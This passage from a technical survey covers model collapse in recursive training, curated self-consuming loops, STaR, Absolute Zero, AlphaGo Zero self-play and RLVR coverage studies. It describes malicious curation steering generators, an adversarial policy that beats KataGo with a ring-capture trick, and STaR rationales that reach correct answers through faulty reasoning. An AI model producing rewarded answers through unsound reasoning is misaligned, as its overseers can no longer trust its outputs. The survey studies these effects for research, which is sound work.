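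*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict all this. It concludes that mixing in real data generally does not prevent collapse unless the synthetic share of the training data shrinks toward zero, and that larger models often collapse more severely. The disagreement is again partly about definitions. The paper compares a model trained on mixed data with one trained on the same amount of purely real data. Any excess error counts as collapse under the strictest definition listed in *Context Collapse* (2026), but not under the one Gerstgrasser and colleagues use.

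*Strong Model Collapse* treats the mismatch between synthetic data and reality as fixed, while in Turgeman and Tirer's loop the synthetic data improves as the model does. Turgeman and Tirer's result seems more applicable to a loop that keeps receiving human data, and *Strong Model Collapse* to a single round of training on data from a flawed model.

### Stability around an anchor

Bertrand and colleagues also prove a theorem about return. Their loop retrains the model on the original real data plus λ synthetic examples for every real one. Let θ* be the best model that the chosen family allows, and let ε measure how far even that model is from the real data. If

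λ(1 + *L*ε/*a*) < 1/2,

where *L* and *a* describe how smoothly and how sharply the training objective peaks around θ*, then a model that starts close enough to θ* converges on it. The condition requires at least two real examples for every synthetic one. With finite samples, the model stays near θ* with high probability but does not reach it exactly.

The condition is sufficient, but Bertrand and colleagues leave open whether it is necessary. Schaeffer and colleagues warn against treating the condition as a threshold below which collapse is inevitable. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to any share of synthetic data if the model family fits the real data well enough.

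The rate of convergence matches the toy model's. When the model family fits the data distribution perfectly (ε = 0), a small deviation from θ* shrinks each generation by a factor of λ/(1 + λ), which is the synthetic share of the data. At 90% synthetic, the factor is 0.9, so the deviation again halves in about 6.6 generations. The real data determine θ*, so the model returns to what those data support.

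Han and colleagues get a similar pull from a filter trained on samples labelled good or bad. Fitting a model to the samples the filter keeps brings the parameters back towards those of the good samples. They claim that this prevents collapse even when the sample size stays constant, but their proof assumes that sampling noise vanishes over time, which they justify by letting the sample size grow, if only slowly. The filter can correct the model only because the labels contain information about the right answer.

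### Convergence on what curators prefer

People who use image generators often get several candidates and publish only one. Ferbach and colleagues model this by having the system generate *K* candidates, of which a curator picks one with probability proportional to *e*ʳ, where *r* is a fixed reward. The next model trains only on the picks. As *K* becomes large, the probability of an output *x* changes according to

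*p*ₜ₊₁(*x*) = *p*ₜ(*x*) *e*ʳ⁽ˣ⁾ / (average of *e*ʳ under *p*ₜ).

This example uses the same toy selector, and a preference of 1.5 to 1 corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.41. The effect is weaker with fewer candidates. If curators choose between only two, the disposition that starts at 1% reaches about 6% after ten generations instead of 37%.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of *e*ʳ, where *r* is the reward, rises every generation by an amount that depends on how much *e*ʳ varies among the outputs, until the variation is gone. In the limit, the model produces only outputs with the highest reward that the first model could reach, and it produces them in their original proportions. If curators like oak trees and beech trees equally, and more than anything else, the model keeps both in their original ratio, at least while samples are large enough to prevent drift.

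The result also connects these loops to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to raise a reward while penalising it for moving away from its starting point. When people choose from many candidates in each round, *t* rounds of curation have the same effect as training once with a penalty of weight 1/*t*. People who choose which images to post are therefore in effect training the next generator in this way, with a penalty that weakens every round.

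Ferbach and colleagues rewarded an image generator for pictures that a classifier labelled as aeroplanes, and within ten rounds aeroplanes dominated its output. Selection can also amplify a trait that nobody chose to reward. When they instead rewarded the classifier's confidence, whatever the category, the mix of categories still became increasingly uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some categories than others.

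Mixing in data from a fixed reference limits this. The average of *e*ʳ still ends up higher than in the reference, but the model stays within a set distance of the reference if the proportion of curated data is small enough. This may not protect much against hostile curators. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), adding a limited amount of real data did not stop malicious selection from steering the model.

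Riis shows that selection can also preserve structure that copying would lose. The n-gram models in this analysis write by looking several words ahead, and their text becomes the next training corpus. If the text is published unfiltered, the corpus loses any structure that lookahead could exploit, but some of that structure persists indefinitely if a publication rule rewards quality that short-range prediction cannot produce. Riis calls such selection "self-sustaining" because the preserved structure keeps lookahead worthwhile. However, the structure does not sustain itself in the enactive sense, because the quality standard is a fixed part of the set-up and does not depend on the structure it preserves.

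### Where real language models differ

*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* calls the distributions it studies "almost toy-like", and Riis does not claim that modern language models behave as n-gram models. A Gaussian has one peak and a regression has one correct set of weights, whereas a language model's many dispositions share the same weights. Training it on one kind of text can therefore alter its behaviour on another. The stability theorem applies only near an optimum, and nobody knows how to check whether a large model is near enough. In Turgeman and Tirer's test with an image generator, quality stopped improving after some rounds when the synthetic share was high, which their Gaussian theory does not predict.

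Real networks also copy imperfectly. Gilestro compared trained networks with the pure drift model. Networks that generate sequences spread some probability onto items they had never been trained on, which slowed collapse but filled the output with spurious variants. An image model concentrated on its most common outputs and collapsed faster than the drift model predicts.

The first kind of error matters for the question of return because a learner with a built-in leaning towards certain outputs will push each generation the same way, and a chain of such learners can converge on that leaning. This would be a third source of return, besides anchors and selectors, and like them it would not depend on exercise.

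The curation theorem assumes that the model can represent any distribution, that it learns its training distribution perfectly, and that the reward never changes. In practice, developers revise their reward models, sometimes because of what earlier models did. A selector that changes in response to the model could behave quite differently from the fixed one in the toy example.

Scale matters most for telling which of these forces is at work. With a million independent answers per generation, a disposition found in 1% of them typically shifts by chance by only about 0.01 percentage points each generation. A one-in-a-million disposition still has a 37% chance of vanishing in a single generation. Real answers are not fully independent, so drift will be somewhat faster. Even so, if a common disposition changes visibly within a few generations of a loop this large, drift is very unlikely to be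 the cause. The selector, the outside data, the sampling settings and the network's own bias are more likely causes.

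## Experiments that feed outputs back without selecting them

Real neural networks make errors that the toy model leaves out, so one cannot predict from its formulas alone which dispositions a training loop will lose. The research teams in the experiments below did not select the better outputs for training, but several used sampling settings that favour likely outputs. These settings explain much of the results.

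### A language model trained on its own continuations

The best-known experiment is by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million weights, on Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into passages of 64 tokens and had the model continue each passage for another 64. The next model trained on these continuations and wrote its own continuations of the same original passages, and so on.

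Shumailov and colleagues measured performance on real articles by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average −log *p* penalty. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. Training on generated text then raised it, but it is hard to tell by how much. They give the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a rise from 20 to 28, though that doesn't fit a starting value of 34, or an increase of between 20 and 28 points, which would be far larger.

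The models degraded only slightly when a random 10% of the original data was mixed into each round. But these models also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the original data may not account for the whole difference.

Over the generations, the models wrote more and more text that was highly probable under the first model. They also began to produce some passages that the first model would almost never have written. In one example, given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about church architecture, the model at generation five listed languages, and the model at generation nine listed jackrabbits by the colour of their tails. In this example, the subject disappeared well before the grammar did. The prompts in every round were the original human-written passages, which set the subject, so a fully closed loop might have drifted further.

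Rare wording disappeared partly by chance and partly because Shumailov and colleagues generated text by beam search, which here kept only the five most probable continuations at each step. This pruned unlikely phrases before the next model could learn them. Beam search also tends to produce repetition, so they ran the loop again with a penalty on repeated phrases. Perplexity roughly doubled compared with the original run, which suggests that repetition alone did not cause the decline.

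### Image generators with no real data, fixed real data and fresh real data

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, trained an image generator from scratch in every generation. They measured quality (how closely its images resemble real ones) separately from variety (how much of the range of real images they cover).

In one loop, each model trained only on faces that earlier models had generated. A faint cross-hatched pattern appeared in the early images and grew stronger with every generation, though nobody wanted it or selected for it. Alemohammad and colleagues suggest that the network's architecture produces the pattern. If so, each network adds some cross-hatching to what is already in its training images, and the pattern would grow even if copying alone did not strengthen it.

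A second loop generated handwritten digits. The digits drifted from their real shapes and merged with one another, and by the tenth generation they were illegible. Alemohammad and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a setting that samples closer to the most typical outputs. The digits stayed legible, but nearly all the variation within each digit disappeared. In both loops, sampling at the model's own probabilities reduced quality and variety together, while sampling closer to the most typical outputs preserved quality but reduced variety faster.

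Keeping the original real images in every training set slowed these losses. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded from their graph that a fixed set of real data only delays the decline, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues dispute that reading. When each generation included enough new real images, quality and variety did not keep falling.

In simulations of that third arrangement with bell curves, some synthetic data helped, because the previous model's samples carried information from real data that the next model would not otherwise have seen. But when sampling favoured typical outputs, too many synthetic samples made the fit worse, and the number that could be added without harm did not keep growing with the amount of real data.

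### Replacing old data or keeping it

Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of replacement and accumulation. They trained language models with between 9 million and about 125 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After each round, the latest model wrote a new collection of the same size, and a fresh model trained either on the new stories alone (replacement) or on all the stories so far (accumulation). Since TinyStories, the "real" data here, was machine-written, the data that serve as an anchor do not have to be human-written.

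The table gives the average −log *p* penalty on original stories for the smallest model, at two sampling temperatures.

| Model and training data | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| First model, original stories | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Fourth model, all data kept | 1.74 | 1.75 |
| Fourth model, larger synthetic set replacing old data | 2.18 | not run |
| Fourth model, old data replaced | 2.39 | 5.82 |
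| Tenth model, old data replaced | 2.91 | 9.85 |

*Lower is better.*

Ten rounds of replacement at temperature 1.0 raised the model's perplexity from about 6 to about 18. At temperature 0.3, which strongly favours likely words, perplexity reached about 19,000. Lowering the temperature therefore did far more damage than the closed loop did at temperature 1.0. A larger synthetic set undid some of the damage but not all, as the regression formulas predict.

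When all the data was kept, the fourth model was slightly better than the first. The improvement probably came more from the extra training that comes with a larger pool than from anything new in the generated stories. These runs lasted only about five models, so they are weak evidence about what would happen after fifty.

In the sample texts from the eighth and tenth models trained with replacement, sentences no longer made sense and some words were invented. But the stories still had mothers, grandmothers and friends in them, and one still ended with an attempt at a lesson about sharing.

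Results for other kinds of data were less uniform. Replacement made a model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules much worse in the first synthetic round and only slightly worse over the next several, while accumulation kept its error roughly constant. With replacement, a generator of celebrity faces eventually produced a single face over and over. Accumulation preserved large differences such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to vanish, and the error kept rising slowly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment by Martínez and colleagues in which a different generator, trained on a much smaller dataset, deteriorated quickly even with accumulation.

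Chance cannot explain why the glasses disappeared. Each round added 163,000 generated faces, so even if only 1% had worn glasses, there would have been about 1,600 examples. The network must have been generating glasses less often than they appeared in its training data. Rare dispositions can therefore disappear either because a batch happens to contain no examples or because the network under-produces them.

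The same model could still draw glasses. It was a variational autoencoder, which can compress a real photograph into a short code and redraw it from that code. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues gave it photographs of people in glasses, it redrew the glasses accurately. They suggest that the codes for such details had come to occupy a smaller part of the space from which the model samples. The model had lost the disposition to draw glasses but not the ability. Counting glasses in its spontaneous outputs would not have shown that the ability remained. A disposition lost in this way may be much easier to restore than one whose underlying ability is also gone.

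Gender differences, by contrast, needed no special protection to persist. With so many faces per round, chance barely shifts the share of a trait found in half of them. Such a common trait persists unless the network or the sampling setting biases the outputs against it.

### When a loop exaggerates a bias

*Data Feedback Loops*, a 2023 paper by Rohan Taori and Tatsunori Hashimoto, covers a related problem: how models can amplify dataset biases when their outputs become training data. Suppose 60% of the answers in a model's training data are numbered lists. If the model reproduces that rate, its successor will learn roughly the same rate. But if it always gives its most probable answer, it will use a list every time, and its successor will be trained only on lists.

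Low temperatures fall in between. Sampling at temperature *T* raises the odds of one option over another to the power 1/*T*. If a single token decides whether an answer becomes a list, and 60% of answers start as lists, a temperature of 0.3 raises that share to about 79% after one generation and 99% after two. A starting share of 40% falls to about 21% and then 1%. At temperature 1.0 the loop reproduces the bias, while at lower temperatures it exaggerates whichever option is already in the majority.

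In the toy calculation, low-temperature sampling can restore a habit that a developer has weakened, provided the habit still appears in most answers. If the developer pushed the rate of lists from 99% down to 70%, it would climb back to about 94% in one generation, but if they pushed it down to 40%, lists would die out. No anchor or reward model favours lists, so the starting majority determines which option wins, somewhat as the simulated robot's history determined which behaviour came back. But the sharpening comes from the temperature the developer chose, and it would restore an equally large majority of answers *without* lists just as readily. Real answers involve many tokens, so the effect in a language model could be weaker or messier.

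### Forecasting the loss of a rare kind of output

Long chains of retraining are expensive to run. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) ask whether measurements from single rounds are enough to predict the outcome of six rounds.

Zhang and colleagues' main image experiment used small pictures of T-shirts and bags, with bags as the rarer kind. Each training set held 128 images, some new and real and the rest generated by the previous model. The researchers tracked the share of generated images that a classifier labelled as bags, and also the share of *typical* bags, meaning images whose bag score from the classifier was at least the median score of the real bags it recognised.

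In one setting, bags made up 20% of the real images, and each round used 72 real images and 56 generated ones. After six rounds, typical bags had fallen to 82% of their original share. When Zhang and colleagues also added random noise to the generated images before reusing them, typical bags fell to 57% of their original share, even though the classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags. The noise had turned some T-shirts into images that the classifier labelled as bags, and had made the typical bags less typical.

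The share of outputs with a given label can stay the same while the outputs themselves change. For example, a language model might keep using numbered lists in 60% of its outputs while more and more of those lists contain only one item. Anyone tracking only the rate would conclude that the disposition had persisted.

Zhang and colleagues count a run as a failure if typical bags end below half their original share. The amount of fresh data made a large difference, as did the noise:

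| Real images per round (of 128) | Noise added | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | no | 42% |
| 72 | no | 9% |
| 72 | yes | 35% |
| 112 | yes | 8% |

When bags were rarer, making up 1.25% to 12.5% of the real images, the risk exceeded 20% in 15 of the 16 noise-free settings. This fits the finding in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that recursive training loses rarer words sooner.

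Zhang and colleagues make a forecast by training many models for one round each, on training sets with different numbers of bags, and recording what each model produces. They then calculate from these records how likely each number of bags is to lead to each other number in the next round, and chain six of these steps together. For the four settings in the table, the forecast risk was off by about 3 percentage points on average. On simpler two-dimensional data, the average error was between 2.6 and 5.7 points for nine of ten kinds of model. The method gives the risk for one rare kind that the user names in advance, and does not predict which of several will disappear first.

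These forecasts assume that the number of completed rounds makes no difference, so six bags in a training set have the same expected effect in round five as in round one. If repetition entrenched a disposition, so that similar data changed it less in later models than in earlier ones, the forecasts should be wrong in a consistent direction. Their accuracy suggests that earlier rounds affected a model mostly through the contents of its latest training set.

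The tenth kind of model, a diffusion model with a deterministic sampler, was an exception, with an average error of 16 points. Its stray outputs accumulated from round to round until they made up 47% of what it produced on the rare side. The earlier rounds therefore had a lasting effect on this model, but the accumulated errors made the rare kind less stable.

### The dispute over the word "collapse"

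These experiments found quite different kinds of damage, and researchers have called nearly all of them collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues list four meanings of the term: error that grows without limit, concentration on one or a few kinds of output (such as the single repeated face), convergence towards uniform output, and the amplification of artefacts (such as the cross-hatching).

Under the definition in *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025), any change in a model's predictions that results from training on its own outputs counts as forgetting. This makes forgetting true by definition whenever predictions change, and the paper calls the resulting explanation of degradation "tautological". A model whose use of lists moves from 60% to 61% has forgotten something by this definition, but that is no reason to expect the model to get worse.

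*Learning by Surprise* (2024) gives a definition of collapse that is more useful for studying dispositions. It defines collapse as a deviation from real data that grows over repeated rounds, measured along one dimension at a time, so a model can collapse in vocabulary without collapsing in grammar. But the paper also treats a growing deviation as a sign of irreversible drift, which goes too far. A growing deviation might still be reversible, and one would have to try to reverse it to find out.

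*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) uses separate terms for loops that keep getting worse and loops that level off, which is the distinction behind the dispute over Alemohammad and colleagues' graph. This does not resolve every disagreement about remedies. *When AI Eats Itself* (2024), a review, describes fixed and fresh real data as "only temporary relief", whereas Alemohammad and colleagues found that enough fresh data stopped the decline. The review argues largely that good real data is scarce and the right balance is hard to maintain. That may be true, but it would make the remedy hard to sustain rather than ineffective.

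The dispute is also about whether full replacement is realistic. Schaeffer and colleagues complain that predictions of disaster assume it. That is a fair criticism of headlines, but several researchers who studied full replacement did not present it as normal practice. Alemohammad and colleagues call it a worst case that mainly reflects "niche examples", and *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) calls it the "most extreme case", useful for studying how much a model can change from one generation to the next.

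Neither full replacement nor accumulation closely matches a real pretraining run. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' accumulation experiments, no new human data arrived and nobody filtered the generated data, which is why they describe the setting as in some sense "maximally pessimistic". Real developers get new human text, filter what they collect, and also take in text from other companies' models, a case that *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) examines. Full replacement is still the more informative test of whether dispositions sustain themselves, because it removes the stored data that could otherwise keep a disposition in place.

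### Whether a lost disposition comes back

None of these experiments tested whether a particular trait returns after being disturbed partway through a loop. They also didn't compare two loops that differed only in whether outputs with the trait entered the training data, which a test of whether exercising a trait helps sustain it would require.

Alemohammad and colleagues' experiments with fresh data come closest to testing for return. They started loops from models of different quality, for instance by fitting the first digit generator to either 2,000 or 3,000 real images, and then trained every later generation on the same mix of 2,000 new real images and 2,000 synthetic ones. Within a few generations, the loops were equally far from the real data, at a distance that depended on the data mix and the sampling setting rather than on the first model, as one would expect if the fresh data acted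 as an anchor. But the experiments varied the starting model's overall quality, not a specific disposition. Two models can also be equally far from the real data in different directions, so the loops may not have reached the same state.

Zhang and colleagues did not study whether typical bags recovered. The bags' share could fall below half its original level in one round and rise again in the next, but the failure rates reflect only the final state.

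Claims that the damage is permanent therefore go beyond the evidence. Shumailov and colleagues write of "irreversible defects", and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* describes recovery from collapse as "nearly impossible" without citing an experiment that attempted it. Permanent damage is plausible in a closed loop that has lost every example of some output, but much less plausible in a loop that receives new real data, or in a model that can still draw glasses when its input includes them.

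The review recommends ways to restore a failing model, such as adding human data, sampling less cautiously and going back to an earlier saved version. It also suggests limits on synthetic data, from 60–90% for low-risk creative work down to 10% or less for medical, legal and financial uses, but cites no experiments for these figures. All these remedies depend on the developer stepping in, so even if they work, they would not show that a disposition can recover by itself.

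A suitable experiment could use a small model. After three rounds of the loop that retrains on children's stories, one could remove half of the stories with happy endings from the next training set, then let the loop continue undisturbed. Copying alone would leave the rate of happy endings near its new, lower level, but stored stories or a low temperature could raise it again.

A recovery at temperature 1.0 with all the old stories discarded would be the informative result, but the network's built-in leanings could still explain it. Testing that would require a second loop that started with few happy endings. If both loops ended at the same rate of happy endings, the built-in leanings would be the likely cause. If each loop returned to its own earlier rate, something about its history must have survived in the generated stories.

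## Experiments in which an outside check selects the outputs

A loop that trains a model on all of its outputs has no way to favour right answers over wrong ones. For mathematics, code and games, developers can select outputs with a check that doesn't depend on the model, such as an answer key, a program that runs the code, or the rules of the game. Models trained this way often become much more accurate. The improvement could come from the model's own practice or from the check, and these experiments can be used to separate the two at least roughly.

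### Keeping the reasoning that ends in a right answer

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, gave an early demonstration with GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights. They had thousands of questions with answers, but only a small set of worked examples showing how to reason towards an answer. The model had to supply the rest of the reasoning itself, in rounds of four steps:

1. The model reads the worked examples, then writes out its reasoning and an answer for each question.
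2. A program compares the answer with the answer key and keeps the reasoning only if they match.
3. Where the model was wrong, it tries again with the right answer in the prompt as a hint. If the new reasoning ends in that answer, the program keeps it and deletes the hint.
4. The researchers fine-tune on everything the program kept, and the resulting model starts the next round.

Every round fine-tunes the original GPT-J, so earlier rounds affect later ones only through the kept text. The hints are included because, without them, problems the model cannot solve would never contribute training examples and the loop would stall.

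Suppose the problem is 47 + 38, and the model works digit by digit. It might write "7 + 8 = 15, write 5, carry 1; 4 + 3 + 1 = 8; answer 85", which the program keeps. If it leaves out the carry, it gets 75, and the program discards the attempt. The model then tries again with the correct answer, 85, in the prompt. It may include the carry, but it may also write "7 + 8 = 15, write 5, carry 0; 4 + 3 = 8; answer 85". The two mistakes cancel out, so the program keeps the attempt, and the next model trains on both mistakes.

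Later rounds give some protection against bad reasoning, which survives only where it keeps leading to right answers. For example, a model that has learned that 4 + 3 = 8 will answer 41 + 32 with 83, and the program will reject that answer. Bad reasoning rarely leads to right answers in arithmetic, where Zelikman and colleagues found that a mistake in the working nearly always made the final answer wrong. It leads to right answers much more easily in multiple choice. One model, asked where a small dog would bark after a squirrel ran home, correctly chose "tree" but gave the reason that squirrels are not small dogs.

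With five options, a guess is right a fifth of the time. If half of a model's attempts use sound reasoning that always succeeds and the rest are guesses, 83% of the attempts that pass the filter are sound. If the next model copies that proportion, the figure after another round is 96%. When the prompt includes a hint that gives the answer, the filter no longer selects for sound reasoning, because any reasoning can end in the supplied answer. One model that had seen hints during training argued that a man would wait for his wife at an airport, where people wait for flights, and then chose "train station", the answer in the key.

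The loop still raised accuracy on arithmetic, commonsense questions and school word problems. With hints, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round. After 16 rounds, the model got 89.5% of sums of up to five digits right, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on answers without reasoning. Accuracy rose from 36.6% to 72.5% on commonsense questions and from 3.1% to 10.7% on word problems. In a run that added longer sums partway through, the model also solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, which it had never trained on.

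The method only works if the model has some ability to start with. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, could not start improving even on arithmetic. Sampling more randomly to find more right answers didn't help either, because most of the added answers came with bad reasoning. In arithmetic, the model's written steps eventually became meaningless and it stopped improving.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

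Developers now more often apply the check through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Unlike STaR, most versions also use the wrong answers, training the model to make them less probable.

In a common method called GRPO, the model answers the same question several times, and the procedure scores each answer against the others:

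advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If two of eight answers are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the text of the right answers more probable and the text of the wrong ones less so. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the scores don't differ, so the model has nothing to learn from them.

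*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traces this approach from STaR to OpenAI's o1, among the first to use it at large scale, and then to DeepSeek's R1, the first model with published weights to match o1. People still supplied the questions in all of this work, so Zhao and colleagues had the model write its own.

Each task consists of a short program, an input and an output. The model proposes a program and an input, for example a program that doubles a number and adds one, with the input 5. Python runs the program and gets 11. The task counts as valid if the program runs without errors, avoids a list of risky software packages, and gives the same output twice. The same model then tries to solve a task with one part missing. It predicts the output, finds an input that gives 11, or reconstructs a program from examples of what it does. Python checks the answer.

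The model earns rewards for both roles. A correct solution earns 1. A proposed task earns 1 minus the rate at which the model solves it, so a task that the model solves in a quarter of its attempts earns 0.75. A task that the model always or never solves earns nothing. This pushes the model towards tasks that are hard but possible, and the tasks get harder as the model improves.

Zhao and colleagues started the loop with a single program that returned its input. After training, a 7-billion-weight model specialised in code had improved from 56.6 to 61.6 on average across code benchmarks, and from 23.9 to 39.1 in mathematics, which the training tasks did not include. Its overall average of 50.4 was 1.8 points above that of the best earlier model of its size, which had trained on 57,000 human-curated problems. But the earlier model had started from a general version of the same model family,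 and when Zhao and colleagues also started from the general version, their model averaged only 46.8, compared with 48.6 for the earlier model. "Zero data" refers only to this stage of training, since the models had already learned from huge amounts of human text and code.

They then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Without training for the proposing role, the average fell by 1.4 points. When the model no longer saw its own earlier tasks while writing new ones, the average fell by 3 points. This record of the model's past behaviour therefore affected its later progress, even though the model was instructed to write tasks that differed from the earlier ones.

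### Self-play in Go

A game-playing program can also generate its own opponents. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves and learned only from games against itself.

Its neural network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move, *p*, and an estimate of who will win, *v*. A search procedure uses the network to explore how the game might continue, with 1,600 simulations per move, and returns improved move probabilities, π. The program plays both sides this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner, *z*, which is +1 or −1. Training then reduces

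(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*,

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term makes the network better at predicting the winner, and the second makes its moves more like those that the search chose. The improved network then guides the search in the next games.

The rules score only the final result. The search picks the individual moves using the network's own estimates, so part of the selection happens inside the system. The results of finished games keep correcting those estimates.

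After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues saw no sign of the program forgetting what it had learned earlier, but it did drop some moves it had once played often. Ten hours into training, it most often played a weak move in the corner. At 47 hours, its most common corner sequence was one that professionals also use, and it later played a previously unknown variation more often.

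Playing a sequence was not enough to entrench it. The program stopped playing even its most frequent sequence once its search and results favoured something else, a check that the simulated robot's habits did not face.

### Weaknesses that self-play did not expose

Self-play should find weaknesses, since a player that is its own opponent can exploit any mistake it notices. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested a real program, KataGo, which learns in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero and was then the strongest publicly available Go program.

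Researchers trained an opponent against a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it lost to human amateurs. It beat KataGo by getting it to leave a large ring-shaped group of stones open to capture. The strategy also worked against other leading Go programs, and human experts learned to use it themselves.

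*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, was to start some self-play games from positions that showed the ring attack. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. The third was a new Go program that used a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network from KataGo's.

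| Repair | Against known attacks | Against newly trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play from ring positions | never lost to the original attacker | lost 65% of games; a later version lost 56% even with 16 times as much search |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | lost a few per cent of games | lost 81% with little search, but only 4% with eight times as much |
| Different kind of network | lost 2.5% to the original attacker | lost 78% |

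*Results for the repaired programs in Tseng and colleagues' tests.*

The repairs made attacks require more computation, and defending against any one fixed attack required little. But new attackers beat every repaired program, and most of these attackers found another version of the ring trick. In the nine-round experiment, the defender kept beating the earlier attackers, but this may have depended partly on its training data, which still included games from every round.

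Since changing the network did not remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play is a likely cause. A program that only plays opponents of equal strength may stop exploring and settle on a way of judging groups of stones that fails when the stones form a ring. The rules of Go scored all of its games correctly, but they could not score games it never played. An outside check can only select among outputs the system produces, and this limit also matters for language models.

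### New abilities or old ones made more frequent

A model that gives more right answers after RLVR may have learned to solve new problems, or it may solve the same problems more reliably. To tell these apart, researchers use pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of *k* attempts. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* is

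1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@256 is closer to a measure of coverage, meaning how many problems the model can solve at all. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time adds almost nothing to pass@1, but the model has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original base models usually caught up and overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The table shows results for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, over the course of GRPO training.

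| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

*Share of problems solved, from Yue and colleagues.*

Most of the improvement on new problems came in the first 150 steps, when coverage barely changed. Over the next 300 steps, first-attempt accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones, while coverage of new problems fell by more than 4 points. The early drop in coverage was small and depended on the algorithm. At a similar stage, one alternative to GRPO had slightly higher coverage than the base model.

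The base models could already solve nearly all the problems that the trained models solved. On a set of 30 competition problems, the base model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model could solve all but one of them.

A wrong argument can still end in the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest problems to check whether the base models had succeeded by lucky guesses. On one school mathematics benchmark, the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did so for 23. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the coding results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's answers, but they checked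 only two problems.

Training on a stronger model's answers increased coverage. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), as currently practised, mostly concentrates the base model's existing abilities, whereas a stronger teacher can add new ones.

Several replies argue that this depends on how developers run the training. ProRL, cited in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026), claims that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims the same for training on a planned sequence of problems. Longer training alone is unlikely to be enough, since coverage kept falling as Yue and colleagues trained longer, but they leave open whether much larger runs could overtake the base model.

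The choice of problems seems to matter more. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that standard training enabled the model to solve some it previously couldn't, but also made it lose the ability to solve a growing number of others. The total it can solve can therefore fall even as it learns to solve new problems. When training used only problems on which all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's. The more often the model already solved a problem, the larger the losses that training on it could cause. Comparing eight failures with one another teaches the model nothing, so the gain presumably came from penalties on the failed answers or from successes in later attempts.

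*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that the losses fall mainly on problems the base model rarely solves. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, eight attempts have a 92% chance of all failing. Training can then commit the model to another approach before it has produced a right answer. The toy model can lose rare outputs in the same way, even when its selector favours them.

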